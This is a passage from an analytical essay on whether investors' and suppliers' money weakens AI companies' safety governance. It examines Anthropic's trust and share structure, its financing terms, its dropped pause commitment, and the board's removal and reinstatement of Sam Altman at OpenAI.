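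On the first reading, this refutes the ratchet argument as a general law. Anthropic had enormous compute bills and repeatedly raised money from investors, yet its formal protections against them grew stronger. Investors won a board seat and a veto, but gave these up when the company went public. The third and fourth premises, that investors win concessions that weaken the lock and that companies do not get them back, are both false in this case.

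The evidence is weaker for a company in trouble, because Anthropic has never had to raise money from reluctant investors. When it filed, it had plenty of cash, and demand for its shares far exceeded supply. Even after years of easy fundraising, the trust may not survive a bad year, and the trust agreement provides a way to end it.

The second reading is that the mission lock now depends on seven founders whom no investor or member of the public can remove. They can block almost anything shareholders propose, and if Mowshowitz is right, they need only their employees' support to overrule the trust. The ratchet could then work through the founders, because an investor or supplier could weaken the lock without votes by convincing them that the company would fall behind without its money.

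The trust has some power over the founders, because its directors are a majority of a full board and a board can dismiss a chief executive. But a dismissed founder might keep a say over the Class F share and could ask the employees for help. Whether the trustees can restrain the founders therefore depends on the same amendment rules that determine whether the founders can remove the trustees.

Legal scholars asked similar questions around the time of the listing. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, wrote a Fortune commentary, *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), which was summarized as "Anthropic’s mission needs machinery." On 10 November, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who studies unequal voting rights, spoke with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* about what would make safety commitments last when they conflict sharply with profit. Ortutay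 reported a few days later that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise to benefit humanity.

The founders' departure would both strengthen and weaken the lock. Once at least five of the seven founders have left their joint company, Class F disappears and the trust has the most power on the board. But the Class A holders then hold the entire general vote, and the founders can no longer use it to protect the trust from them.

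## Influence that leaves the voting rights untouched

Amazon, Google and the other large companies that finance Anthropic have almost no votes there, so the capital ratchet argument fails at Anthropic if judged by votes and board seats. A revised version drops the claim that the rules must change and holds that the need for money changes what a company does while its mission lock stays in place. This happens, on the revised version, because funders gain informal leverage, the power that comes from supplying what a company needs rather than from holding votes. Weiss names capital, computing power and specialised knowledge as sources of this leverage.

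This version of the argument is more plausible than the original but much harder to test, because a quiet change of priorities may not leave a record the way a charter amendment does. A company may also become less cautious without pressure from its funders, because it is copying its rivals or because its leaders have changed their minds.

### Employees and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes such leverage to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold equity and also provide something the company cannot do without. They have more power than ordinary shareholders, who can only vote or sell, because they can cripple the company by leaving. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders and then gave large stakes to superstakeholders.

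Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so they pay partly in shares. These shares change how much risk their holders want the company to take. Suppose an employee expects $1 million in future salary, which they will lose if the company fails. A cautious plan would make the company worth $100 million for certain. A risky plan has a 50% chance of making it worth $300 million and a 50% chance of destroying it. Without shares, the employee prefers the cautious plan, which is worth $1 million to them against an average of $500,000 for the risky one. With 2% of the company, they prefer the risky plan, which is worth an average of $3.5 million to them in salary and shares, against $3 million for the cautious one.

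But shares also make it expensive to leave. Employees usually earn them over several years and forfeit any they haven't yet earned if they resign, so equity gives staff a reason to protect the company's value but weakens their threat to quit. The threat becomes credible when someone else offers to cover the loss.

OpenAI's investors attached conditions to the 2024 and 2025 funding rounds, and SoftBank was able to demand a restructuring without supplying any staff or computing power. This is evidence against the chapter's claim that traditional shareholders pose virtually no threat.

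### Five days at OpenAI

The chapter's main case is the dismissal of Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board removed him as chief executive, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The directors had the legal power to do this, and neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote them out. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him resigned, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

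Testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit shows how OpenAI's board failed in its attempt to remove Altman. By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and to buy out their OpenAI shares. One co-founder put the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged offering up to $29 billion but denied demanding Altman's return, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. If all 770 had left, $25 billion would have averaged about $32 million each.

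Investors gave the staff another reason to side with Altman. OpenAI's employees had been about to sell some of their shares, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that outside investors were pulling out and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return, at a valuation of $80 billion, about 2.8 times the previous year's $29 billion.

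Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus". In her view, the offer made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

The offer also meant that if the board held firm, the same researchers would probably continue the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Without the offer, holding firm would probably have left a damaged OpenAI that still belonged to the nonprofit and could try to hire again. Directors who cared only about the mission could therefore reasonably have preferred to take Altman back, like the sincere guardian in Weiss's example.

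Microsoft's earlier investment put it in a good position to make the offer. It had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Their 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 engineers at OpenAI, so about one in ten engineers there worked for Microsoft. Microsoft also had a strong reason to act, even though OpenAI capped its investors' returns. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025. This confirms press reports that the caps would grow, at least for Microsoft.

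Nadella's influence continued after Altman returned. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. He said he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, pointed out that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. But the nonprofit's directors choose their own successors, so one week's influence over who joined the board could affect it for many years. In this respect the episode fits the revised ratchet argument very well, because an outside company helped choose the board without any change to the rules.

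The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI's need for money gave Microsoft influence. OpenAI was not asking Microsoft for a new investment that week, and the accounts of Nadella's testimony mention no threat to withhold funds or servers. Nadella may not have needed to make one, since Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off.

Capital mattered mainly because it gave the staff somewhere else to go. Competition among investors helps a company refuse any one investor's terms, but it also helps employees defy the company's guardians. If Microsoft had stayed out, Altman could probably still have raised money for a new company, as Mira Murati later did for Thinking Machines Lab. Even an AI company that paid for all its compute from revenue would face the same danger if investors were eager to fund its researchers elsewhere.

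We also don't know how strongly money influenced the staff. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. Nadella said that even he could not get a straight answer from the directors. Murati, then the chief technology officer, has since testified that Altman told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. If the directors had published such evidence immediately, some employees might have supported them. More than 90% of the staff signed the letter, presumably including recent hires who had earned few shares, which suggests that equity was not the only motive. The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened is speculative.

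One remedy it considers is to give employees more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it does not, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. The penalty would have to be large, because if releasing a model early raises the share price by 30%, an employee who loses less than 23% of their award still comes out ahead. The penalty also would not affect shares that employees already own. Such awards typically pay out after three years, and some harms from AI may take longer to appear.

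### Suppliers who finance their customer

Anthropic depends on more suppliers than OpenAI did in 2023, and its filing describes how several of them finance it. The table draws on Rijo and on Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), and includes changes Zinner reported after the listing.

| Supplier | Financing not yet used | What Anthropic must do to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10bn, until December 2030 | Meet conditions in certain compute contracts, and revenue targets for the previous twelve months |
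| Amazon | Up to $15bn, in $5bn steps | Reach milestones for compute capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5bn | Take delivery of more AMD chips and put them to use |
| Broadcom | Up to $42bn | Owe rent on equipment leased from Broadcom, which is all the money can pay for |

The published conditions reward growth but not caution. Suppose Google's revenue target were $60 billion and Anthropic expected $65 billion. If the trust's directors delayed a model for safety reasons and revenue came in at $57 billion, Anthropic would lose $8 billion of sales, and Google could also defer the financing. Google would not have to object to the delay or even know the reason for it. Anthropic has blacked out the real targets, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it could lose before missing them.

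For now the effect is probably small. Google, Amazon and AMD together have $27.5 billion left to offer, about 11% of the roughly $250 billion available to Anthropic. The same conditions would matter much more to a company with only a few months of cash.

Broadcom has the most detailed rights. Its loans are notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, and they would cover about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease of Google-designed chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period carry 13%. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it, so $1 billion borrowed for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

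Certain defaults would also make much of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's ability to pay it with the notes. The financing could therefore become hardest to use when Anthropic needed it most. Anthropic has warned investors that Broadcom's double role creates "potential conflicts of interest".

Broadcom would have a lot to lose if Anthropic defaulted. It expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, it guarantees $29 billion of debt on chips that Anthropic already leases, and it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. If Anthropic missed a payment, Broadcom would be more likely to offer a waiver in return for a larger order than to bring down the company. The larger order would be a concession to a supplier, but it need not affect Anthropic's mission.

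Zinner rightly warns that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them. Suppliers have had few chances to use them. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's further financing by 30 June and says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. It also expected to sell no notes to Broadcom before its listing. The lack of any reported pressure is therefore weak evidence that suppliers would hold back in a bad year. Signs of pressure would include a deferred payment, a waiver that came with new terms, or a policy change soon after a supplier complained.

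A supplier can have leverage over a company without owning its shares or lending it money. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor owned by Musk's SpaceX, about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted capacity arrives in December 2026. From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Musk could take a great deal of computing power away from Anthropic within months.

Anthropic's compute contracts could discourage caution even if its suppliers said nothing, because it must pay many of the bills whether or not it uses the capacity. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 comes to about $5.9 billion a month. If half of that paid for training new models, Anthropic would still owe about $9 billion for training capacity during a three-month halt. It could use some of that capacity to serve customers, but probably not all of it. Signing such contracts makes a later pause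 more expensive, and investors' money allows executives to sign larger ones.

### Anthropic's conduct and its funding

Anthropic changed its position on money from the Gulf states as its need for capital grew. According to CNBC, in 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer for the Anthropic shares held by the bankrupt exchange FTX, citing national security. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He added that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round that September.

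The message is good evidence for the revised argument because Amodei was writing to his own staff and gave the need for capital as the reason for a decision he said he was not thrilled about. He also wrote that investors who were expected to join later rounds would gain some soft power, which might make their other requests harder for Anthropic to refuse. He proposed seeking purely financial investments and turning investors down if they asked for more.

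But the message concerns whose money Anthropic would accept, not how carefully it would build or release its models. Amodei still opposed putting large training centres in the Gulf, which he considered more dangerous than taking investment. He also blamed competition. Anthropic had argued that no AI company should depend on the region, but when its rivals went ahead, he thought staying out would put it at a disadvantage.

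The second change concerns a commitment central to Anthropic's mission. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also cited the lack of government action and security measures that no company could achieve alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on risk. Time reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

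Fortune notes that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in a funding round the same month. The coincidence means little, because Anthropic raised money so often. In at least five of the ten months from February to November 2026, it closed a round, signed a large financing agreement or sold shares to the public. A decision made in a randomly chosen month of that period would have had about an even chance of coinciding with one of these events.

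There is also no public evidence that an investor asked for the change. Investors may have had a reason to oppose it, since Fortune attributes part of Anthropic's popularity with business customers to its focus on safety. The trust, whose directors were not yet a majority of the board, did not prevent the change.

In November 2026, two days before Anthropic completed its share sales, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist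 Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. The statement shows that Anthropic lost the trust of many people who study or care about these risks, but not who or what made Anthropic race.

### Would rivalry have been enough?

If Anthropic had never needed investors but its rivals had still raised as much as they did, its published argument against pausing alone would have been just as strong, because the argument depends on what other developers do. A commitment it made in 2023, when it was smaller and hoped that governments and other companies would follow, would probably have been just as hard to keep.

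Google pays for much of its AI work from its own profits, so it offers a rough comparison. In February 2025 it removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google does have shareholders, and a pledge about weapons differs from a commitment to pause, but its case suggests that a company can abandon a safety commitment without needing outside money.

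If no AI company could raise money from investors, each would have to expand from its own revenue, the race would be slower, and a company would lose less by pausing. Investors as a group may therefore have pushed Anthropic towards dropping its commitment, partly by funding its competitors, even if no individual investor wanted that. A trust at one company can do little about this, because the pressure comes from money that went to other companies.

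Some evidence could help to separate the explanations:

| | If investors caused a change | If competition caused it | If leaders' own judgement caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Just before a round closes or a funding condition falls due | After a rival's release or change of policy | After new research, or a change of leader |
| Documents | Requests in term sheets, side letters or waivers | Internal comparisons with rivals | Earlier private statements of the same view |
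| When the company has plenty of cash | Fewer changes, and perhaps reversals | Changes continue | Changes continue |
| Companies that fund themselves | They mostly keep their commitments | They drop them too | No clear pattern |

Several causes can operate together, and leaders may sincerely change their minds because the old view had become expensive. The Gulf message supports the first two explanations, because Amodei wrote that Anthropic needed the money to keep up with rivals. Anthropic's published reasons for dropping the pause commitment point to competition and its leaders' judgement, though companies seldom admit publicly that investors have influenced their safety policy.

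Anthropic's reserves now allow a better test, because the company could pay its contracted compute bills for a few years without raising more money. If it weakens more of its commitments in that time, investors' bargaining power will be a poor explanation, unless a supplier's contract or the share price visibly influenced the decision. If it becomes more cautious, its earlier need for money will look more important. Comparing it with OpenAI over the same years would help, because OpenAI faces similar rivals but has much less spare cash.

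Internal documents would be better evidence of funders' influence than timing is. Nadella's vetoes over OpenAI's directors became public in court two and a half years later, and only because Musk had sued. No trial has yet exposed Anthropic's dealings with its funders in the same way, so the lack of similar evidence about Anthropic does little to show that its funders lack similar influence.
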